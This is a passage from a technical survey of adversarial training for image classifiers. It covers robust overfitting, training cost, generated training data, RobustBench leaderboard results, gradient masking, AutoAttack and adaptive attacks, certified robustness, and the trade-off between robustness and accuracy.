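Rice and colleagues repeated the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 experiment and followed it over 200 epochs. After epoch 100 they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth. Robust accuracy on test images quickly rose to 57%, then declined to 49% by the end of training. Meanwhile the loss on attacked training images kept falling and clean accuracy on test images rose slightly, so a trainer watching only those two measures would have missed the decline. They named it robust overfitting,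 and found it with other datasets, budgets and training methods. The drop in robust accuracy ranged from about 1 percentage point on one collection of house-number photographs to more than 20 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images.

The two kinds of overfitting need different checks:

| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An epoch or a few | Many epochs, often after the learning rate first drops |
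| Accuracy against the training attack, on training images | Jumps up | Keeps improving |
| Accuracy against the training attack, on new images | Jumps up | Declines |
| How to detect it | Run a stronger attack, even on training images | Run the same attack on images kept out of training |

The remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some labelled examples, attacks them with PGD during training, and keeps the weights that did best. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. The weights they chose this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% of the best weights from any epoch. Choosing the weights by the test set itself would inflate the final score.

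They also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images at random. None of these did better on its own than stopping early. Larger networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards.

Much of the apparent advance of TRADES over the Mądry group's method also came from early stopping. The published robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%. With the same network design and the same kind of attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from the older method by keeping its best weights. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The adjustable weight in TRADES is still a useful control, but comparing two training methods means little unless both had the same chance to stop early.

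*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as a problem that remains central, and early stopping and averaging the weights over training as partial remedies. However, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a simplified image model can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data. Their proof requires a moderate budget and a clear enough signal in the data. Someone training a full-size network can't easily check these conditions, but can measure robust accuracy on held-out images.

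### What the training costs

The extra computing follows directly from the loop. Ordinary training makes one gradient computation per batch, a forward pass through the network and a backward pass, to find out how to change the weights. PGD needs one gradient computation for each of its K steps, to find out how to change the images. The weight update then adds one more. Adversarial training therefore needs

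K + 1

times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, for the same network and the same number of epochs. The seven steps used on CIFAR-10 give a factor of 8, the 40 steps used on digits give 41, and single-step training gives 2.

Wong and colleagues also tested "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses each backward pass to update both the images and the weights, so an epoch takes about as many gradient computations as in ordinary training. On the same hardware, an epoch took 13.1 seconds with the free method, 25.4 with single-step training and 104.9 with seven-step PGD. The last two took 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as the free method, close to the 2 and 8 that the formula predicts.

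Total training time depends on the number of epochs as well as the time per epoch, and some methods need more epochs. To reach a robust accuracy of 45%, the free method needed 80 epochs and PGD only 10, so both took about 17 minutes. Single-step training took about 6 minutes. TRADES takes a little more computation than the K + 1 figure because each update uses both the original and the altered images. Attacks on held-out data, trial runs to choose settings and any increase in the size of the network also add to the total.

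Raff and colleagues give a much higher figure, writing that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training a conventional one. They cite the Mądry group's paper, but the attack steps in that paper account for only 8 or 41 times as much. Reaching 100 to 1,000 times would take 99 to 999 attack steps per batch. Zhang, Yu and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than ten times, which fits the ten steps they used on CIFAR-10.

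Network size might explain part of the gap. One of the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 networks had layers ten times as wide as the original design. A layer's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so the wide network would need about 100 times as much computation per pass, or 800 times with the attack steps included. But an owner might want the larger network anyway for its clean accuracy, in which case only the factor of 8 is due to adversarial training.

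The choice of baseline can distort the comparison even more. Wong and colleagues estimated that their own hardware would take about 83 hours to run the Mădry group's original code. With a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, seven-step PGD reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, which is more than 280 times faster for the same defence. Comparing an old adversarial run with a modern ordinary one therefore gives a huge multiple, most of it unrelated to the attacks.

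The correct multiple matters when an owner decides whether to harden a model. Raff and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model can cost up to $100,000 to train. At 8 times the computing, the adversarial version would cost about $800,000, and at 1,000 times it would cost $100 million, which would rule it out for most companies. For a small model that costs $40 to train, even 1,000 times the computing would cost only $40,000. The owner also has to pay again whenever the model needs retraining, which may be often if attackers keep changing their methods.

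## Data augmentation and generated training data

Adversarial training needs a great deal of computing. Data augmentation needs less, but it does little against an attacker on its own. It adds altered copies of the training data, such as cropped, flipped or noisy versions of the same photographs, and developers of image classifiers use it routinely. It can help as part of adversarial training, though newly generated images help much more.

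### Typical changes and worst changes

Augmentation and adversarial training both change the training images, but they choose the changes differently. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, compare the two goals. Training on random noise has the same objective as adversarial training, except that it averages the loss over random changes instead of taking the maximum:

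min_θ E [ average over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

A model can have a low average loss and still fail badly on a few rare changes to its inputs, which are the ones an attacker looks for. The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used shows how rare these changes can be. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε and the weights have average size m, the model's weighted sum moves by ε·m·n. If the shifts are in random directions, most of them cancel out, and the sum typically moves by only about ε·m·√n. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, so the attacker moves the sum about 55 times as far as typical random noise does. Training on random noise would almost never include a change similar to the attacker's.

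Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested the difference with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. Three numbers describe any such change, so they could imitate a thorough attacker by trying 775 combinations on each picture. They compared standard training with two alternatives. One applied a random rotation and shift to every training image. The other drew ten random changes for each image and trained on whichever gave the highest loss, which is a crude form of adversarial training. These are the results on ImageNet:

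| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after one random change | Accuracy after the worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random changes | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Both alternatives drew their changes from the same range, so the large gain in the last column came from picking the worst change. Picking the worst change made training take about six times as long.

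Random changes did much better on easier images, raising worst-case accuracy from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 96% on handwritten digits. When an attacker can vary only three numbers, random sampling can cover much of what the attacker could do, but it can't when the attacker controls thousands of pixels.

### Fog is not an attacker

Augmentation makes classifiers more reliable when nobody is attacking them. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) blended training photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures, keeping the original labels. They tested the resulting network on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of simulated damage, including fog, snow and motion blur. It got 9.5% of these wrong, compared with 26.4% for a network trained with ordinary crops and flips.

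They also attacked both networks using 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. PixMix raised robust accuracy from 8.7% to 17.9%, the highest of the eight methods they compared. Several popular methods did worse under attack than crops and flips alone. These included Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture, MixUp, which blends two pictures, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture onto another. On ImageNet, the attack reduced accuracy to zero whichever method they used.

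Adversarial training is equally unreliable against fog. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that it can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fog or altered contrast. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports more mixed results on CIFAR-10, where training on random noise did better overall but adversarial training did better on blur.

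Kireev and his co-authors found that the effect of adversarial training on accuracy for damaged pictures depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Their standard model classified 74.6% of damaged CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%. A large budget lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and accuracy on damaged pictures falls with it. A system owner who expects both bad weather and attackers therefore has to test for each separately.

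### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Augmentation can also supply the starting images for adversarial training. The trainer crops or mixes the images, then runs the attack on the results. For some time this seemed to add little, for example when Rice and colleagues tried Cutout and MixUp.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a clear improvement by combining augmentation with weight averaging. During training, they kept a second set of weights, θ′, and updated it after every step:

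θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ

θ is the network's current weights and τ was 0.999, so θ′ changed slowly and blended the weights from many recent steps. They used θ′ for the finished model. Averaging works somewhat like a vote among recent versions of the network, and it helps most when those versions are equally good but make different mistakes. It helps less during robust overfitting, because each new version is worse than the last. CutMix prevented this decline, so the averaged network kept improving until the end of training.

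Without weight averaging, the best robust accuracy with CutMix was about the same as with ordinary crops. With averaging, CutMix was 3.06 percentage points better on a medium-sized network, and MixUp was 0.91 points better. On a larger network, CutMix with averaging reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, up from the previous best of 57.14% without additional data.

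### Generated images

Extra photographs had helped more than this. The network that scored 57.14% without them scored 65.87% when its developers added pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. But the collection's creators withdrew it because it contained offensive images, and many owners have no comparable supply of extra data.

The earlier *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), by Rebuffi's group, suggested that augmentation couldn't close the gap because altered copies stay close to the originals and so add little new information. The group tried adding images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. With one million of these images and CutMix, robust accuracy reached 64.20%.

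Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, developed this into a three-step method:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original 50,000 photographs.
2. Generate new images and use the ordinary classifier to label them.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

Training with 100 million generated images gave 66.10%, slightly more than the network with extra photographs. The ordinary classifier has no resistance to attack, but it only has to label images that nobody has tampered with. The method can fail if the classifier's labels are often wrong or the generator leaves out some kinds of realistic image.

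Generated images can help even when they look bad. Gowal and colleagues also tried a very simple generator, which recorded how pixel values varied together within each class and drew random images with the same statistics. These images were extremely blurry, but mixing in one for every four real photographs still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Robust accuracy fell when they made up more than half of the mixture.

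Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that better generated images help more. They kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model, which could also generate images of a requested class. Their largest network, trained with 50 million generated images, reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy.

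They measured the effects of quantity and quality on a smaller network:

- **Quantity:** Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked at 54.4% and fell to 45.3% by the end of training. With 500,000 images it reached 62.8% and stayed there. Increasing the number to 50 million added less than two points, probably because the network was too small to use them all. Training six times as long with 20 million images gave 67.3%.
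- **Quality:** With one million poor images from a hurried run of the generator, robust accuracy was 57.8%. With one million of its best images, it was 63.4%.

Once the training set included generated images, CutMix no longer helped. It gave 62.8%, compared with 63.4% for ordinary crops and flips. In the earlier experiments, CutMix had helped mainly by preventing robust overfitting, and the generated images already did that.

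Generated images need not make each epoch slower. Wang and colleagues kept each epoch at 50,000 images, most of them generated. But their best network trained for 2,000 epochs, ten times as many as Rice and colleagues used in their experiments on robust overfitting. Generating the images also takes computation.

The benefit depends on having a good generator, which may be hard to get for more varied images. Wang and colleagues also ran tests on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. Images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet, which has many more real photographs, raised it to 31.3%. An owner with little data may therefore still need a generator trained on someone else's data.

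### Progress on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard that tests defences with a standard group of attacks and accepts lower scores from stronger ones. These entries show how the best results on CIFAR-10 have changed at a budget of 8/255:

| Method | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
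| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and it still ranked first in April 2026. Generated images account for only part of the rise in robust accuracy, because the networks also became larger and were trained for longer. Clean accuracy rose too, and is now close to that of RobustBench's standard model, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

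MeanSparse, a newer method that adds a filter to Bartoldson's network, scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard attacks, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the network without the filter. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97%. They used the images that Wang's group had generated, but trained a vision transformer, a different type of network, for 10,000 epochs. The leaderboard did not list this result in April 2026. If other attacks do not lower it, it is the highest of these scores.

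*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes another use for diffusion models. Training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representation of images improved adversarial training further.

All this progress was measured on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 42.66%.

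### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson's group wanted to know whether more computing would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, including this one:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the loss on test images, combining clean and attacked performance. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments, with B and E depending on image quality. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects E, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

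The formulas suggested that Wang's best network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, and that a smaller network trained on more images would do better. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a network of 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. With the same amount of training computation, robust accuracy rose by about one point to 71.59%, and the smaller network needed less than a third of the computation to run. They then used more computation to train a larger network, which reached their record of 73.71%.

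In the long term, however, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation their best network needed.

The formula predicted the loss well for levels of image quality that the researchers had left out when fitting it. But the forecast is uncertain because it goes far beyond the experiments, and they studied only one family of networks. A better architecture or training method could change the constants. The forecast is stronger evidence that simply enlarging the current method is impractical than that no method can pass 90%.

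### Attacked images that also fool people

The ceiling may be partly due to a flaw in the test, which assumes that the original label is still correct after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption using the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify each one.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, and some of these no longer showed anything recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like something else. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people.

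Assuming people would recognise every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and people's accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%.

This was a small study, and all three participants belonged to the research team. Some of the photographs were also hard to recognise before the attack, although people's accuracy was 25 points higher on the unaltered versions. Even so, the result casts doubt on 100% robust accuracy as a goal at this budget, because a model would have to label a picture "horse" even after the attack had made it stop looking like a horse.

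As defences improve, a larger share of the remaining errors on the leaderboard may come from pictures whose labels are wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes designed to fool a robust network were more likely to fool people than changes designed to fool a standard one. But about 1,900 of the 2,629 images were still valid, so most of the network's failures were real.

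### Larger collections of images

Developers can also collect more data without using adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests used visible changes, such as geometric patterns drawn over the picture, added objects, simulated damage and artistic versions of familiar things. The attacker had no access to the models' gradients, and no perturbation budget limited the changes.

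Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower on average. At that rate, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower it by only about 13.5 points, roughly the same as the 13.4-point reduction associated with ten times as many parameters. The models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the modest effect of data may be partly due to model size.

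Careful selection of training data may matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on curated data and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models were trained on about 155 times as much data and were slightly less robust. The two model families also use different training methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of curation.

These tests are a poor guide to how networks handle small, carefully calculated changes, and the leaderboard is a better one. But they show that training on particular alterations can have a narrow benefit. Zimmerli and colleagues trained some networks further on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The networks learned to cope with patterns of other shapes but not other colours, and an attacker could easily change the colours.

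## Testing whether a defence holds

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a failed attack doesn't show that every attack would fail. Bartoldson's record network got 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images wrong under attack. Those errors are certain, but the network is known to classify the other 7,371 correctly only under the attacks tried so far. Likewise, an attack success rate of zero against a language model means only that the attempts made so far failed.

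Trying every permitted change would give a defence's true robust accuracy, but there are far too many to try. At the usual budget, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 different levels, which allows more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ versions of a typical image. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The attacker also has the easier task because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

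### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even though there are still changes to the image that would fool the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily it can happen. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. For an image with the correct label y, the gradient of the usual loss is

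∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇ₓz_i

If every score is multiplied by 1,000, the highest score is still the highest, so the network gives the same answers and has the same weaknesses. But when the network is right, p_y is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and rounds the other probabilities to 0. Every term in the formula becomes 0, so the attack has no direction to follow.

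One published network produced scores large enough to cause this. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs and 79.67% under an attack using the usual loss, but it fell to 41.16% under an attack using a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The network's designers had tested it more carefully and claimed only 43.17% accuracy under attack.

Masking can also come from a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding, or from randomness that changes the gradient on every run. Some defences process the image so many times that the gradient vanishes or grows too large to use. All seven gradient-hiding defences in the 2018 study by Athalye's group relied on one of these effects.

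One of the seven defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed robust accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% under the same limit on changes to the image, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, and the network never learned to resist a stronger one. Another team had dismissed a more thorough attack on their randomised defence as computationally impossible. Athalye's group overcame the randomness and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

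### Signs of a false result

Some results make sense only if the attack is working badly. Athalye's group listed five:

- **A one-step attack beats one with many steps.** The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- **An attacker who can't see inside the model beats one who can.** The second attacker has all the first one's information and more.
- **Random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed.** A targeted search should do better than luck.
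- **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still available.
- **An unlimited budget doesn't bring complete success.** If attackers can change pixels by half their range, they can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can tell which was which.

The Mądry group had already run all of these checks on their adversarially trained networks, which is one reason to trust their results more than most. But a defence can pass these checks and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise treating the five signs as conclusive, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

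### A standard set of attacks

Researchers used to choose and tune their own attacks, and a badly tuned attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps the ones that help.

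An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Different attacks succeed on different images, so two attacks that each fool the model on 40 images out of 100 might together fool it on 50.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Plain adversarial training held up fairly well, with the Mądry group's network falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. But a variant of adversarial training that generated its training attacks differently fell from 60.6% to 36.64%.

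AutoAttack is still commonly used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and uses it to test image classifiers. However, Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed to break that defence.

### When to design an attack for the defence

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they chose to study in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They found that researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Their own successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. One defence involved so much randomness that it misclassified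 some unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same picture until the defence misclassified it. Tramèr's group concluded at the time that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

Another of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. By design, a tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output can change abruptly and the gradient is valid only over a very short distance. Its designers claimed 52.4% robust accuracy for one network, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, which is one of the five signs, and running it more thoroughly reduced the figure to 7.40%. For a different network that combined k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues reduced a claimed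 50.0% to 0.16%.

This case led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. They also exclude from the leaderboard any model that has zero gradients, has random components, or solves an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable against such models. Anyone testing one of these models needs an adaptive attack from the start.

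The warning can miss a problem, as it did with MeanSparse, the filter added to Bartoldson's network. When a value inside the network is close to its average, the filter replaces it with the average, so small changes there have no effect and the gradient is zero. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledged in *MeanSparse* (2024) that this masks the gradient, but reported that adaptive attacks removed only a little of the benefit. A later attack used a smooth approximation of the filter to calculate gradients and removed all of the benefit.

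RobustBench lists corrected scores for MeanSparse on two networks, and for another addition called a neural ODE block:

| Addition | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | After a further attack | Same network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson's network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block, on Rebuffi's network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

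Each of the three additions seemed to improve a strong network, but the modified network turned out to perform worse than the original. A tester should therefore design an attack for any new component, whether or not the warning appears.

### Surviving attacks, proofs and random tests

An upper bound on robust accuracy is more useful for ruling out deployment than for justifying it. If an owner needs 90% robust accuracy and testers measure 74%, the system already falls short, and better attacks can only lower that figure. If testers measure 95%, the owner still has to judge whether real attackers might be more skilled or more patient than the testers.

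Certified robustness is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the tester can prove that no permitted change alters the answer. It gives a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy on those images. RobustBench includes one certified CIFAR-10 network, published in 2020, with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24%. Attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on these test images is between the two figures.

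This certainty came with a large loss of accuracy. The network scored only 44.73% on clean inputs, about the same as the Mądry group's network achieves under attack. On handwritten digits, a certified network did much better, with a proven accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, the highest of the nine digit networks that Croce and Hein tested.

A proof also applies only to the specific images checked, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, whereas a deployed system receives new ones. The system could run the proof on each new image, but this would show only that similar images get the same answer, which could be wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that exploits this by changing an image more than the certified budget allows, in ways that people don't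 notice, so that the system certifies the wrong answer. A certificate is therefore most useful when the system's owner has reason to think that attackers can't exceed the budget.

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model's answer stays correct after a random change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured it for 229 models. These are the results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, where changes of up to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1 are close to the usual budget:

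| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct after random changes up to 0.03 | Still correct after random changes up to 0.12 | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

A model can be almost perfectly reliable under small random changes to its input and still have no resistance to attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

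The two columns for random changes count only images that the network classified correctly before the change, which favours the adversarially trained network. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all images that each network gets right. With small random changes, this is about 93% for the standard network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. With the larger changes, it is about 45% and 80%. An owner who expects slight camera noise and no attackers might reasonably prefer the standard network, but one who expects heavy noise might want adversarial training even without an attacker.

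### A testing procedure

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences, but warned against following it mechanically. They thought that a useless defence could probably pass every item, and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all. With that caution, a tester could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the threat model, assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Decide in advance which results would rule out deployment.
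2. Finish the defence and measure its clean accuracy.
3. Check that the attacks work. They should succeed against a similar model without the defence, and doubling the number of steps should make little difference.
4. Run a standard set of varied attacks, such as AutoAttack for image classifiers.
5. Look for the five signs of gradient masking, comparing the attacks image by image as well as on average.
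6. Give the code and the trained model to people who didn't build the defence, and ask them to design an attack on it.
7. Try realistic changes outside the budget, such as rotating the picture.
8. Count an input as a failure if any permitted attack succeeded on it. Report the result with the clean accuracy, the threat model and the attacks used.
9. If anyone changes the defence because of the results, start again from step 2.

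## What adversarial training costs and what it does not cover

Adversarial training takes several times as much computing as standard training. Lost accuracy may be a bigger drawback, since a hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, whether or not anyone attacks it. The model also learns to resist only the kinds of attack used in training, and attackers can try others.

### The loss of clean accuracy

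Papers that propose a defence usually give the hardened model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy that the same network would have reached with standard training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked out the difference for 186 adversarially trained models listed on RobustBench. These are the average losses of clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Images and perturbation budget | Models | Compared with the best standard model | Compared with the same or a similar network | Compared with exactly the same network |
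|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value changes by up to 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, the whole change has a length of up to 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, each value changes by up to 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, each value changes by up to 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing with the best standard model exaggerates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, because that model usually has a different and stronger design. The last column is the most useful for someone deciding how to train a particular network, but it covers only 90 models. For another 94, Bunzel found no published accuracy for a standard version and used a related network instead.

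At least one of these substitutions looks like a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.1%, which Bunzel puts 20.2 points below its standard counterpart, implying that the counterpart scores 95.3%. Bunzel uses the same score for that counterpart on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, and another standard network of the same family scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point figure is therefore a safer estimate for CIFAR-100, although it comes from just ten models.

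In the CIFAR-10 comparison, a typical standard network gets 96% of images right. Its adversarially trained version would lose eight points and get about 88% right, which roughly triples the error rate, from 4% to 12%.

The averages include many old models, and newer ones do better. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the record network by Bartoldson's group comes within about one point of the clean accuracy of RobustBench's standard model, but a standard network of the same size, trained on the same generated images, might also be more accurate than that model. None of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could pair with a standard network beat its counterpart by more than about 0.4 points.

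### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, designed a simple task in which nobody can avoid the trade-off. The label is either +1 or −1, and the classifier has to work it out from two kinds of evidence, or "features":

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Many weak features are each only slightly informative. Suppose there are 100, and each is a random number with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a variance of 1. The sign of any one of them matches the label only about 62% of the time.

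Together, the weak features predict the label very well. Their average still has a mean of 0.3 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100 = 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore favours a classifier that relies on the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. If the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.6 from each weak feature. Their mean drops from 0.3 to −0.3, and the average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, so its sign doesn't change.

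| The classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The TRADES paper (Zhang et al.) divides a classifier's errors into ordinary mistakes and errors that arise because an input is too close to the decision boundary. The first classifier in the table makes almost no ordinary mistakes, but nearly every input is too close to its boundary. The second makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of inputs and has no boundary errors.

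No combination of the features can achieve both 99.9% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average about −0.3 can arise in two ways that a classifier cannot tell apart. The label may be −1 and the strong feature wrong, as it is for 5% of ordinary inputs, or the label may be +1 and an attacker may have shifted the weak features.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of ordinary inputs. Even if all those mistakes fall on the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong, it gets at most a fifth of that 5% wrong. It must therefore follow the weak features at least four times out of five when they disagree with the strong one, and an attacker can exploit this every time. Its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct, or 19%.

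In general, Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

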